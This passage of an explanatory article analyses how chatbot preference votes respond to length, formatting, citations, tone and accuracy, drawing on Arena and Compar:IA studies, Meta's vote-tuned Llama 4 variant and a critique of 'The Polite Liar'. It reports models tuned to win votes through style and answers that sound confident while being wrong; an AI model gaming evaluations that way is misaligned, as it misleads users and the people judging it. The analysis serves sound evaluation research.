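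$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\xi_A - \xi_B + \sum_k \gamma_k z_k)}}$$

As before, $\xi_A$ and $\xi_B$ are the models' strengths, and each $\gamma_k$ is the weight of one feature, such as length. LMSYS fitted the strengths and weights together to the votes. The leaderboard shows only the strengths, so it ranks the models as if all answers had been equally long and equally formatted.

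The calculation can separate a model's strength from its style because each model's style varies between answers. Suppose model A usually beats model B, and does so more often when its answer is longer. The calculation attributes the steady part of A's advantage to $\xi_A$ and the part that varies with length to the weight for length.

Length had a weight of 0.249, which means that an answer one standard deviation longer had 28% better odds of winning, equivalent to 43 rating points. Lists, headings and bold text had weights between 0.019 and 0.031, or about five points at most. When LMSYS left length out of the analysis, the weight for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, because answers with many lists tend to be long and the weight for lists then included part of the effect of length.

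ChatGPT-4o stayed in first place after the adjustment, but several models below it changed rank. xAI's Grok-2-mini fell from 6th to 18th and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini fell from 6th to 11th, while Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

Whether those moves corrected a bias depends on what the weight for length stands for. Imagine voters who care only about how many useful points an answer makes and are indifferent to wordiness. Let $\beta$ be the weight they give to a difference in $\log n$, and let $n$ and $w$ vary independently. Since $\log L = \log n + \log w$, a regression that includes only length gives it a weight of roughly

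$$\gamma \approx \beta \times \frac{\text{Var}(\log n)}{\text{Var}(\log n) + \text{Var}(\log w)}$$

where the variances describe the differences between paired answers. If the number of points and the wordiness vary equally, $\gamma$ is half of $\beta$. Style control would then show a sizeable length effect and mark down the models that give thorough answers, although padding had not swayed a single voter. LMSYS acknowledges the problem with an example of its own: when a model sets out its reasoning step by step, the answer becomes longer and may also become better. Its authors planned randomised trials to address this.

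### Votes in the French arena

The largest recent study of this kind comes from the French government's arena, Compar:IA. Zilinskas and colleagues analysed 137,293 votes on French conversations with 116 models, leaving out ties. In about 11% of cases the conversation continued after the vote, so they measured only the text the voter could have seen before voting.

They added several features to those LMSYS used, including readability, sentence length and variety of vocabulary. To measure variety, they moved a 50-word window through each answer and averaged the share of distinct words inside it. Unlike a plain count of distinct words, this measure hardly depends on the answer's length. The table shows how much the odds of winning rose with a one-standard-deviation lead in each feature, controlling for which models wrote the answers.

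| Feature | On its own | With the other formatting features | With length and language as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headings | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% (not significant) |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% (not significant) | +2.4% |
| Length | | | +8.3% |
| Variety of vocabulary | | | +16.8% |

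The last column uses 127,092 votes because the rest were missing some measurements. A lead in bold text raises the chance of winning from 50% to 52.6%, and a lead in vocabulary raises it to 53.9%. The increase for bold text is worth about 18 rating points, which is the gap between o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in LMArena's sample ranking.

Nearly every figure shrinks from left to right because answers with bold text also tend to be long and to have headings and lists. The data can't show how much each of these features contributes. Bold text and varied vocabulary held up best when Zilinskas and colleagues changed the other features in the formula. Readability made little difference, which weakens the idea that voters reward easy-to-read prose, though readability formulas rely on crude signs such as word and sentence length. The study didn't measure fluency directly. Varied vocabulary could reflect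 better writing or more specific content. For example, an answer about bread that mentions starch, crumb and crystals uses more different words than one that keeps repeating "bread".

Extra length mattered most in short answers. Among answers of below-median length, being longer than the competing answer was associated with 44.6% better odds of winning, compared with 6.3% among longer answers. This pattern would fit voters who wanted complete answers, since a very short answer is more likely to omit something than a very long one. It could also fit voters who simply liked length but lost interest in it after a page or so.

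Bold text mattered mainly in conversations where the user had sent only one message. It was associated with 15.8% better odds of winning the vote in those conversations, compared with 3.1% in longer ones, while the figures for length and vocabulary changed much less. Zilinskas and colleagues suggest that bold text helps voters who have little else to judge by, and matters less once they have seen how each model handles a follow-up question. But users decide whether to continue, so the two kinds of conversation may differ in other ways.

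Adjusting for all the features moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b fell 48 places and its GPT-5.3 rose 43. The arena's own leaderboard uses a different adjustment and more recent data. In July 2026, turning on its style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first and Mistral Medium from second to 28th.

Zilinskas and colleagues tested the adjusted ranking by comparing both it and the raw ranking with benchmarks that involve no human votes. If bold text and length had merely misled voters, removing their influence should have brought the ranking closer to those benchmarks, but it did not. Across the 38 models also covered by the Epoch Capabilities Index, a broad measure of performance, the raw ranking had a correlation of 0.72 with the index. The correlation fell to 0.70 after adjustment for formatting and to 0.64 after the full adjustment.

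The ranking adjusted for formatting did slightly worse than the raw one on all seven benchmarks. This isn't conclusive, because the comparisons share many of the same models and each difference on its own could be due to chance. The index did not cover GPT-5.3 or Mistral Medium, so it can't show whether their large moves were corrections. Benchmarks in mathematics and programming may also have little to do with what French users ask an assistant.

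Still, the result counts against treating the adjusted ranking as the true one. One plausible reason is that more capable models also format more. A model's average use of bold text, lists and headings had a correlation of 0.60 with its raw rating, so adjusting for formatting may also remove some evidence of ability. The formula doesn't include a measure of whether the answers were correct, which a fair test of presentation needs.

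### Citations and votes

Citations let readers check claims, but they also make an answer look well researched to readers who don't open them. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, collected 12,652 votes on answers from models that search the web, and analysed them by the same method as style control. An answer's odds of winning were about 23% higher when it led by one standard deviation in number of citations, and about 40% higher with a similar lead in length. For simple factual questions, the figure for length was only 17%, so voters seem to want less text when a name or a date is enough.

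Miroyan and colleagues downloaded the pages cited in about 800 conversations to check the quality of the citations. An AI model split each answer into claims and judged whether the page cited for each claim supported it, contradicted it or was irrelevant. Votes rose about as much with irrelevant citations (a weight of 0.27) as with supporting ones (0.29). Contradicting citations had no significant effect.

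The researchers conclude that the mere presence of citations may influence voters. This is plausible because few people are likely to open every link, but an answer that makes more claims usually has more citations, both relevant and irrelevant. Voters who wanted thorough answers could therefore have produced both weights without paying attention to the citations. Each weight also applies to a typical difference in the number of citations, not to a single citation, so the weights don't show that one irrelevant citation influences voters as much as one relevant citation. For some citations labelled irrelevant, the page was on a related subject or the claim went slightly beyond what the page said.

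In one randomised test of presentation, Search Arena showed citations either in each company's own style or in a standard one. The style made no significant difference to the votes. The test covered only a small detail of layout, but it suggests that not every visible feature sways people.

The researchers also checked that people weren't voting at random. Three experts judged 100 of the comparisons and agreed with the original voter 68% of the time, leaving out ties, where coin-flipping would give 50%. Suppose that one answer in each pair really is better, and that voters and experts each pick it with probability $a$, independently of each other. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

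$$a^2 + (1-a)^2 = 0.68, \quad \text{so} \quad a = 0.8$$

On that reading, both groups are right four times out of five, a respectable rate. But experts and voters may both favour longer answers with more citations, which would make them agree more often without being right more often. The figure shows that the votes aren't random, but not how much they reflect quality.

### A Llama 4 variant tuned for the arena

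If certain features win votes, a developer can train a model to produce them. On 5 April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model that anyone can download. The announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), cited a rating of 1417 on LMArena, as Chatbot Arena was then called, and attributed it to "an experimental chat version", which was different from the downloadable model. The experimental version ranked second on the leaderboard, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*.

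Within days, LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", in a statement reproduced on the software developer Simon Willison's blog (2025). LMArena changed its policies, added the public version to the site and released more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests, with the answers and votes. Meta had broken no explicit rule, as heise online pointed out in *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, and the model's name on the site included the word "Experimental".

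Meta described the experimental version as "optimized for conversationality". In the released contests, it consistently wrote longer and more heavily formatted answers, with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). Users who downloaded the public version noticed that it lacked this style. AI News reported that the public version ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, once voters had rated it.

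The features LMSYS adjusted for in 2024 did not include emoji or a cheerful tone. Arena's *Sentiment Control* later added both, using an AI model to sort answers into five tones from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, and neutral answers lost to every other tone except mildly negative. Very negative answers did surprisingly well, probably because some users ask a chatbot to insult them. Adjusting for tone and emoji lowered the experimental Maverick and xAI's Grok 3 in the ranking and raised Anthropic's calmer Claude 3.7.

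The episode shows that two versions of a model from the same family can rank far apart on human votes, and that the version tuned for those votes had a conspicuous style. It is weaker evidence that the style caused the gap. Tuning a model for conversation can also teach it to understand requests better or give fuller answers, and voters would be right to reward that. The drop under the new adjustment is ambiguous, like every other result from style control, because a friendly tone may go along with a more useful answer. Arena describes its analysis as observational. The published accounts don't compare how often the two versions were correct, so they don't show whether the experimental version was more or less accurate than the other.

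An arena could settle part of this by experiment. It could use a script to remove the emoji, bold text and headings from the tuned model's answers, then show half the voters the plain version and half the original. Any difference in win rate would be due to the emoji and formatting. Length would be harder to test this way, because someone would first have to decide which words were padding.

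## How much accuracy counts in people's votes

Style control estimates how much length and formatting sway votes, but leaves out whether the answers were correct. Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) included both style and correctness in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*. To find out how much a service would gain by sending each request to the model that best suits the user, they first had to estimate what people like in an answer. They used 128,317 Arena votes on English conversations with 105 models, from the summer of 2024 and from April to July 2025.

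An AI judge, GLM 5.2, scored every answer for accuracy from 0 to 10 and was told to ignore style, length and helpfulness. A 10 meant every checkable claim was correct, and a 6 or 7 allowed for a minor error or an unsupported claim. A 0 or 1 meant the answer was fundamentally wrong, was invented, or failed to address a factual question. For example, one answer got a 5 because it gave the right dates for China's university entrance exam in 2023 and 2024 (7 and 8 June) but said the exam usually falls on the last weekend of June.

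### The choice model

The researchers assume that a voter likes each answer to some degree, which economists call its utility. In simplified form, the utility of an answer with accuracy score $s$ is

$$V = m + \text{style} - a\,L(s)$$

Here $m$ is a constant for the language model that wrote the answer, and covers whatever that model's answers have in common. The style term adds up the effects of thirteen features, including length, tables, emoji and tone. $L(s)$ is the deduction for scoring $s$ instead of 10, and $a$ is how much this voter cares about accuracy, with an average of 1. The chance of preferring answer A to answer B depends on the difference between the answers' utilities, $V_A - V_B$, just as it depends on the difference between strengths in the Bradley–Terry model.

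The full version has a third option, "both are bad", which voters choose more readily for some kinds of question than for others. Fradkin and colleagues used the votes to estimate how much each step on the accuracy scale matters, rather than assuming that all steps matter equally. They required only that a lower score never helps. The table gives the results for a voter with average tastes and an average question, when the two answers have the same style and come from the same model.

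| Accuracy score | Share of answers | Deduction | Chance of beating a perfect answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 0 | 50% |
| 9 | 16% | 0.13 | 47% |
| 8 | 9% | 0.24 | 44% |
| 7 | 4% | 0.29 | 43% |
| 6 | 5% | 0.41 | 40% |
| 5 | 3% | 0.50 | 38% |
| 4 | 9% | 0.76 | 32% |
| 3 | 3% | 1.3 | 21% |
| 2 | 7% | 1.9 | 13% |
| 1 | 4% | 2.9 | 5% |
| 0 | 1% | 5.2 | under 1% |

Accuracy affects votes more than anything else the researchers measured, but mostly at the bottom of the scale. The deduction for falling from 10 to 7 is 0.29, while the deduction for falling from 4 to 1 is about 2.1, more than seven times as large. A perfect answer therefore beats one scored 7 only 57% of the time, but an answer scored 7 wins 73% of the time against one scored 3. The deduction for a score of 0 is imprecise because so few answers got one.

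In nearly four in ten of the comparisons that ended in a win or a tie, the judge gave both answers the same accuracy score, so accuracy could not decide the vote. In the rest, the higher-scored answer won 58% of the time, counting a tie as half a win.

These win rates don't show whether voters overlooked errors or noticed them and didn't mind. Suppose that a share $n$ of voters notice what is wrong with the worse answer and always reject it, while the others choose at random. The better answer then wins with probability

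$$P = n + \frac{1-n}{2}, \quad \text{so} \quad n = 2P - 1$$

For a perfect answer against one scored 7, $n$ is 14%. For a perfect answer against one scored 3, which wins 79% of the time, it is 57%. These are minimums, because if some voters notice an error and forgive it, more of them must have noticed it to produce the same win rate. The win rate of perfect answers over those scored 7 would be the same if one voter in seven noticed the flaw and always voted against it, or if every voter noticed it and gave it little weight.

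The large deductions for the lowest scores also don't prove that voters catch serious falsehoods. The judge gave its lowest scores partly to answers that failed to address a factual question, and it scored creative requests on consistency and following the instructions. Someone who asks for a sonnet and gets a limerick can reject it without checking any facts. The deduction of 1.3 for a score of 3 averages such visible failures with errors like the claim about bread and the fridge, which many voters would miss.

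### A longer answer with a mistake in it

An answer one standard deviation longer than its competitor gains 0.39, so it wins 60% of the time if the two are otherwise alike. The researchers measured length on a logarithmic scale, so adding one standard deviation multiplies the length by a fixed amount. That amount is roughly three if the logarithms follow a bell curve, since about a tenth of the answers had 81 tokens or fewer and a tenth had 1,700 or more.

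Now suppose that one answer is perfect, and the other is three times as long but contains a mistake that brings its score down to 7. The longer answer gains 0.39 for length and loses 0.29 for accuracy:

$$P(\text{long, flawed answer wins}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(0.39 - 0.29)}} \approx 0.52$$

Voters would choose the flawed answer slightly more often than the perfect one. They would choose the two equally often if the flawed answer were about two and a half times as long. An answer scored 3 would have to be about fifty times as long as the perfect one, so in practice length can make up for a small error but not a large one.

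The result also depends on the question. For some questions, the winning answers tend to be long and full of lists, tables and bold text. When a question is one standard deviation above average on this tendency, the deduction for errors shrinks to 0.58 of its usual size, the gain for length rises to 0.55, and the long, flawed answer wins 59% of the time. When a question is one standard deviation below average, winning answers tend to be short and plain, and the long, flawed answer wins 43% of the time.

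As with style control, the weight for length may partly be a fair reward for fuller answers, because the accuracy score doesn't count omissions. In the example, the longer answer might contain one mistake and five useful points that the perfect answer lacks.

### Assertive and tentative wording

Wording affected votes much less than length did. Among answers with the same accuracy score and other features, assertive wording lowered an answer's utility by 0.05 on average, and tentative wording lowered it by 0.10. An assertive answer would therefore win about 49% of votes against an otherwise identical one, and a tentative answer about 47.5%. These results provide no evidence that the average voter rewards confidence.

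These averages can't show whether raters reward boosters or punish hedges, because it isn't clear what the labels cover. Another AI model marked each answer as assertive or not and as tentative or not, but Fradkin and colleagues don't define either term. The closest they come is an instruction they wrote for a simulated user who apparently dislikes assertive wording: "Keep claims measured rather than categorical." The model marked 47% of answers as assertive, whereas Zhou and colleagues found boosters in fewer than 3% of the texts in their preference data, so the assertive label probably includes many plain statements.

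Voters' tastes also varied far more than the averages suggest. Fradkin and colleagues assume that each feature's effect follows a bell curve across voters, and they estimate a standard deviation of 0.41 for assertive wording. On that assumption, about 45% of voters favour assertive answers and about 37% favour tentative ones, so a model that always used either tone would annoy many people.

The averages are consistent with Hosking and colleagues' finding that raters missed more errors in assertive answers. In the choice model, assertive wording changes an answer's utility by the same amount whether the answer is right or wrong. If it helps wrong answers by hiding their errors and slightly hurts right answers by sounding pompous, the two effects could nearly cancel out. The researchers could test this by letting the deduction for errors differ between assertive and other answers.

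### Mistakes in the accuracy scores

The AI judge made mistakes too. Fradkin and colleagues had a second model, Claude Opus 4.8, rescore the answers in 1,400 comparisons. With the sample weighted to match the full data, the two judges agreed on whether an answer belonged in the low (0–3), middle (4–6) or high (7–10) group 81% of the time. But of the answers the first judge put in the middle group, the second kept only 46% there and moved 37% to the high group and 17% to the low group. The two judges ranked the answers in a pair the same way, counting ties, only 58% of the time.

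Random mistakes of this kind make accuracy look less important than it is. If the judge wrongly gives a correct answer a 7 and voters go on preferring it, the data seem to show that they don't mind errors. In the simplest case, the estimated effect is the true effect multiplied by the reliability of the scores:

$$\text{estimated effect} \approx \text{true effect} \times \frac{\text{Var}(\text{true scores})}{\text{Var}(\text{true scores}) + \text{Var}(\text{mistakes})}$$

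The two judges' scores had a correlation of 0.76. If their errors were independent and equally large, the reliability would also be 0.76. The true deduction for a score of 7 would then be about 0.38 instead of 0.29, and the long answer with a small mistake would tie with the perfect one. An answer scored 7 would beat one scored 3 about 79% of the time instead of 73%. These corrections are rough. The researchers deliberately picked many answers that were hard to score, which probably lowered the correlation, but a vote depends on the difference between two scores, which is usually less reliable than either score alone.

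Mistakes that both judges make are harder to correct for, because they leave the scores looking reliable. As with other reference labels, the scores miss falsehoods that fool both judges and voters. A judge that mistakes thoroughness for accuracy would instead make accuracy look more important than it is, since voters like thorough answers for other reasons. Disagreements between the two judges weren't significantly related to length, tables or emoji, but this check can't reveal a bias they share.

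The age of the votes also matters. About 69% of the answers in the data scored 7 or higher, compared with 82% for ten stronger models that the researchers tested separately, and models have improved a great deal since. If most answers now score between 8 and 10, where the deductions are small, fewer votes will depend on accuracy and more on presentation, even if voters care about accuracy as much as before.

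### Voters who seem to ignore accuracy

Fradkin and colleagues estimate that 16% of voters put no weight on accuracy. These voters would choose the long answer with a small mistake 60% of the time, just as often as if it had no mistake. A voter at the 75th percentile, who puts 1.6 times the average weight on accuracy, would choose it about 48% of the time.

The 16% depends on an assumption that nobody prefers less accurate answers. When the researchers dropped it, the formula fitted the votes about equally well, with 10% of voters slightly preferring inaccuracy. A version with three groups of voters fitted better than either. In that version, 35% of voters gave accuracy almost no weight, 48% cared about it roughly one fifth as much as the average voter, and the remaining 17% cared 5.3 times as much as the average. That 17% accounts for about nine tenths of all the weight on accuracy ($0.17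 \times 5.3 \approx 0.90$).

These figures may describe votes better than they describe people. Arena links few votes to the same person, and the researchers treated each vote as independent. Someone who cares a lot about the dose of a drug and very little about the facts in a limerick would look like two different voters. A knowledgeable voter who rightly chose an answer the judge had wrongly marked down would seem not to care about accuracy, or even to dislike it.

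### An earlier estimate

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences*, had found a similar pattern in Chatbot Arena votes on earlier models. They sampled about 5,200 comparisons and had GPT-4-Turbo label 29 properties of each answer, from politeness to the number of minor, moderate and severe errors. They then used a regression to estimate how likely an answer was to win if it did better on one property and equally well on the rest. They also had GPT-4-Turbo choose between the answers in each comparison.

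| The answer has fewer ... | Chance that people prefer it | Chance that GPT-4-Turbo prefers it |
|---|---|---|
| severe errors | 62.9% | 76.2% |
| moderate errors | 52.5% | 58.0% |
| minor errors | 49.0% | 50.1% |

In both studies, answers lost many more votes for large errors than for small ones. When people asked for advice, they most favoured rich information, length and good formatting, while fewer minor errors was among the three properties they favoured least. For questions of knowledge, fewer severe errors and length were both among the top three.

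Li and colleagues conclude that people are less sensitive to errors than GPT-4-Turbo is. That comparison is unfair to people because GPT-4-Turbo had also labelled the errors. If it missed an error, that error could affect neither its labels nor its choices, while a person who spotted the error and voted accordingly would seem to be ignoring accuracy. Four of the researchers checked a sample of the labels and agreed with 85.1% of them.

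The percentages for people are probably too low for two further reasons. The regression started from a strong assumption that every property has an effect close to zero, which pulls the estimates toward 50%. Li and colleagues also left out votes for "both are bad", which voters use to reject two wrong answers. Fradkin and colleagues kept those votes, so their estimates are the better guide to how strongly voters penalize serious errors.

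### Human ratings and benchmarks

Benchmarks avoid some of the problems with AI-judged accuracy, because many of them have known answers. In *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave ten AI agents the same NVIDIA base model and six days to turn it into an assistant. The base model had been trained on large amounts of text, but not yet to act as an assistant. The researchers then tested the ten resulting assistants on 20 benchmarks and had people compare them blind, at a conference and online. For overall benchmark performance, they calculated how much of the gap between the base model and NVIDIA's own assistant each one had closed on 12 of the benchmarks, and took the median.

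The ten assistants' order on the benchmarks was fairly close to their order in the human ratings. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.73, and style control hardly changed it (0.72). This is close to the 0.72 that Zilinskas and colleagues found between raw votes and a broad index of performance in the French arena. But individual benchmarks differed widely:

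| Compared with the human ratings | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| WildBench (an AI judge rates chat answers) | 0.95 |
| Arena-Hard (an AI judge rates chat answers) | 0.85 |
| Median length of the assistant's answers | 0.78 |
| GPQA (difficult science questions) | 0.77 |
| AIME 2026 (competition mathematics) | 0.10 |
| HMMT (competition mathematics) | −0.30 |

With only ten assistants, any correlation between −0.65 and 0.65 could be due to chance. The two benchmarks that correlated most closely with the votes use an AI judge to rate whole answers. Such judges may favor long, polished answers, as people do, so a high correlation with these benchmarks is weak evidence that people reward truth. Answer length alone correlated with the votes about as well as scores on the science questions did.

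Before style control, people rated NVIDIA's own assistant above the ten others. Yet all ten scored higher on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge that penalises wrong answers, and nine were more honest on MASK, which tests whether a model will lie under pressure. An assistant can do well on AA-Omniscience partly by declining to answer when unsure, which voters dislike.

Benchmark scores depend on presentation too. GPQA required answers to end with a line in a set format. One assistant left out that line in 1,504 of its 1,584 answers and scored 2.3%, so the score is almost no evidence of how much science it knows. The assistant with the best AIME score came eighth of ten in the human ratings. It reasoned at such length that it ran out of space in 8.6% of its arena answers, and the site had to prompt it for a final reply. Voters were right to mark it down for that.

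In a second round, the agents had three more days to improve their assistants, using the votes from the first. The correlation between benchmarks and style-controlled human ratings fell to 0.30, although with ten assistants a drop of that size could easily be due to chance. Changes in benchmark scores between rounds were unrelated to changes in ratings (−0.19). One assistant gained 172 rating points relative to NVIDIA's after its median answer grew from 61 tokens to 508, but it closed only another four percentage points of the benchmark gap. Many of its earlier answers were only a line or two long, so people may well have found the new ones more useful.

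Correlations based on even fewer models vary widely. In *DR-Arena*, Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared human ratings of AI search agents with seven benchmarks, each covering four to six of the agents, and found rank correlations from −0.90 to 0.94. Their own automated benchmark had the highest correlation, but it ranked Perplexity's agent above Anthropic's, whereas human voters ranked Anthropic's higher. Gao and colleagues suggest that good writing led voters to overlook some wrong figures in the Anthropic agent's answers. But the two agents were only five rating points apart, which corresponds to the higher-rated agent winning 50.7% of votes, and nobody asked the voters what they had noticed.

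The larger Arena dataset gives a steadier estimate. Fradkin and colleagues found that scoring ten points higher on an index of seven benchmarks was associated with an advantage of 0.25 for the model, equivalent to winning 56% of votes. After they accounted for the accuracy and style of each answer, the advantage fell to 0.11, or 53% of votes. Voters therefore tend to favour more capable models, and the measured accuracy and style of the answers account for roughly half of that tendency. A model's ranking is still a poor guide to the accuracy of any particular answer, since differences between the models' averages explained only 9% of the variation in accuracy scores.

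### How often facts are at stake

Accuracy can affect a vote only if the answers contain claims that could be wrong. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, fact-checked 50 random conversations from PRISM, a dataset built with 1,500 crowdworkers in 75 countries. They spent up to 30 minutes on each claim and treated it as probably unsupported if they found no reputable source in that time. Most of the conversations were about recommendations, feelings, politics or morals. Only 12 of the answers contained factual claims, so accuracy could have affected the vote in at most 24% of the conversations.

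That count probably leaves out some cases where accuracy matters. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale class recipes and travel tips as recommendations, and they might put advice on storing bread in the same group, although that advice depends on a fact about starch. Arena users also ask for facts more often. Of the questions it could sort, Fradkin and colleagues' classifier labelled 38% as information seeking, 13% as coding and 7% as mathematics.

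Even so, an average over all requests will understate how much people care about accuracy when it matters. Suppose facts are at stake in half of the comparisons, and the accuracy score affects the vote only in those. An average deduction of 0.29 for a score of 7 would then mean about 0.58 in those comparisons, and a perfect answer would win 64% of them instead of 57%.

Of the 12 answers with factual claims, nine contained at least one error. Most of the errors were plausible, such as a slightly wrong figure or an invented book by a real author. In two cases the user chose the answer with the most mistakes, which is too few to estimate a rate. In the survey that accompanied the conversations, 49% of the 1,500 participants said an AI should be truthful, more than asked for any other quality, but wanting the truth doesn't help someone recognise a made-up title. One user, an expert on Italian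 comics, did keep testing the model until it invented something, though. Another asked whether COVID vaccines were safe and dismissed the correct replies as propaganda, so people can also vote against accurate answers.

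## When good presentation is part of a helpful answer

Voters penalise large errors heavily and small ones lightly, and they reward length and formatting. Some critics go further and argue that preference scores measure how convincing an answer is. *The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) gives the example of a chatbot that tells someone when a package should arrive without access to any tracking data. The essay uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's distinction between a liar, who tries to hide the truth, and a bullshitter, who doesn't care about it. DeVilling doesn't think the chatbot intends to deceive anyone, but thinks RLHF has trained it to seem reliable whether or not it is, because raters prefer fluent, confident answers to admissions of doubt.

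The argument for this view needs three premises:

- Raters miss many errors.
- Raters reward good presentation.
- Among the answers that raters compare, the better-presented ones are no more likely to be correct.

The argument is that if all three are true, the scores measure persuasion. *The Polite Liar* is a conceptual essay without new data, so its claims about raters depend on the studies it cites.

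### The studies cited in *The Polite Liar*

DeVilling writes that raters often choose a confident, slightly wrong answer over a hedged, accurate one, and cites *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020). For that paper, an early use of RLHF at OpenAI, raters compared short summaries of Reddit posts and could read the original posts. The main results do not compare hedged summaries with confident ones.

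Some results from research on summarizing posts suggest that raters can be careful. Before reading the post, each rater wrote down what the summary seemed to mean, which exposed ambiguities. When some raters made small improvements to summaries, others preferred the edited version 84% of the time, or 76% of the time when the edit shortened the summary. Raters also rated summaries from RLHF-trained models as more faithful to the posts than those from models trained only on examples.

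Fradkin and colleagues' estimates from Arena votes allow a rough test of DeVilling's claim. Tentative wording costs an answer 0.10 on their scale, assertive wording costs 0.05, and a small mistake (an accuracy score of 7 instead of 10) costs 0.29. If two answers are otherwise alike, a tentative, perfect one should beat an assertive one with a small mistake with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(0.34-0.10)}} \approx 0.56$$

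The accurate answer should beat an assertive answer scored 3 about 78% of the time, so the average voter seems to prefer the accurate answer, though only slightly when the mistake is small. These figures are rough because the labels for tone are loosely defined.

DeVilling also relies on *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions* (Ayers, Poliak and colleagues, 2023). Licensed health professionals compared doctors' and ChatGPT's answers to 195 medical questions from Reddit, and preferred ChatGPT's in 78.6% of 585 judgments. DeVilling notes that the professionals did not assess accuracy separately, and infers that they were rewarding presentation. But in the same sentence where Ayers and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, they add that the professionals considered accuracy in their quality ratings and overall preferences.

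ChatGPT's answers were about four times as long as the doctors'. Its win rate fell to 62% against the longest quarter of the doctors' answers, so length or the extra content probably mattered. *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?* (2025) reports that members of the public also rated the chatbot's answers more highly. Those answers had more structure and encouragement than the doctors', but they contained more medical information too, so we can't tell from the ratings which of these qualities people were rewarding.

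DeVilling cites *Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024) for error rates above 17% in specialised legal tools. But Dahl and colleagues tested four general-purpose models, which gave false answers to between 58% and 88% of direct questions about random American federal court cases. The 17% probably comes from *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024), in which commercial legal research tools were asked just over 200 questions and stated falsehoods or misdescribed their sources 17% to 33% of the time. Neither team measured which answers people preferred, so their results show that the models of the time made many mistakes but don't show that raters rewarded them.

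DeVilling further claims that rewarding "I don't know" makes models more truthful but leads users to see them as less helpful. DeVilling cites *Truthful AI* (2021), which discusses how to define, evaluate and govern truthful AI but doesn't report a training experiment. Studies that DeVilling doesn't cite better support the claim that raters dislike admissions of doubt. Zhou and colleagues found that raters chose hedged texts less often than plain ones, and Nahar and colleagues found that people were more satisfied with false answers than with refusals.

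### Which premises hold, and for which tasks

Raters miss many errors in answers to factual and programming questions, even when they can search the web. They can do better when everything they need is on the page, as Stiennon and colleagues' raters did with summaries. But Hosking and colleagues' raters often failed to notice that an answer misrepresented the request, so having the source isn't enough if raters don't read it closely. A birthday poem or a list of dog names may have no factual errors to miss.

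Raters also reward presentation, but they seem to take the task into account. Zilinskas and colleagues used keywords to sort requests in the French arena by task. Answers that led their rivals by one standard deviation in bold text had 39% higher odds of winning for advice and 35% higher odds for summaries, but had no clear advantage for translations, where bold has little use. Answers with a similar lead in code blocks had 13% higher odds for programming and 6% lower odds for writing. These figures are rough, partly because a third of the requests fitted no category, but they are what we would expect if voters cared whether the formatting suited the task.

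Good formatting can also help people understand what they read. Zilinskas and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 103 studies with 12,201 participants, in which cues such as headings and emphasis improved people's memory of teaching material and their ability to apply it. Choosing between two chatbot answers differs from studying, but someone who asks a chatbot for instructions also has to find and remember the important step.

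Some preferences about presentation are matters of taste, so people can disagree without either being wrong. Fradkin and colleagues estimate that a voter with average tastes would choose an answer with a table over an otherwise identical one without it 54% of the time, but that 42% of voters would rather not have the table. They also simulated a service that picks whichever of ten models' answers best suits each user and request. They predict that users would prefer its choice to the answer from the most popular single model 65% of the time, even though the models it picked scored lower on benchmarks, at 63 on average against 70. Whether the service would be more or less helpful depends on whether users know what suits them or are overlooking mistakes.

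Presentation tracks correctness in some comparisons but not in others. *Patient Education in Bariatric Surgery* (2026) reports that chatbots' answers to general questions about weight-loss surgery scored higher than experts' for accuracy and completeness, and were less often misleading or potentially harmful. The researchers deliberately picked questions that chatbots could be expected to answer. For those questions, a rater who chose the more complete answer would also have tended to choose the more accurate one.

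Preferring the longer answer would have worked less well in *Human vs. artificial intelligence* (2025), a study of real questions about medicines. Physicians outperformed ChatGPT, although its answers had a median length of 186 words against the physicians' 77. The evaluators recognised the chatbot's answers in 209 of 210 cases, which may have influenced their ratings.

The conclusion goes too far even where all three premises hold. Scores that are a poor measure of accuracy may still measure whether an answer was clear, complete or suitably worded, and these qualities can make a correct answer more useful. The conclusion is closest to the truth when raters judge factual answers with small errors on subjects they don't know. DeVilling also claims that truth has no influence on what training rewards. That would be surprising if the raters behaved at all like Arena voters, whose choices depended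 more on accuracy than on anything else Fradkin and colleagues measured.

### How a useful cue loses its value

A rater who can't check an answer may reasonably judge it by its tone if the source tends to sound surer when it is right. Imagine a source that answers 70% of questions correctly. It is assertive in 80% of its correct answers and 30% of its wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, 560 are assertive and correct, and 90 are assertive and wrong. By Bayes' rule, the chance that an assertive answer is correct is

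$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{assertive}) = \frac{0.7 \times 0.8}{0.7 \times 0.8 + 0.3 \times 0.3} = \frac{0.56}{0.65} \approx 0.86$$

Only 140 of the other 350 answers (40%) are correct, so a rater who knows nothing about the subject would do well to prefer the assertive answers.

Now suppose the source becomes assertive in 95% of its correct answers and 95% of its wrong ones, as it might after training on preference scores:

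$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{assertive}) = \frac{0.7 \times 0.95}{0.7 \times 0.95 + 0.3 \times 0.95} = 0.70$$

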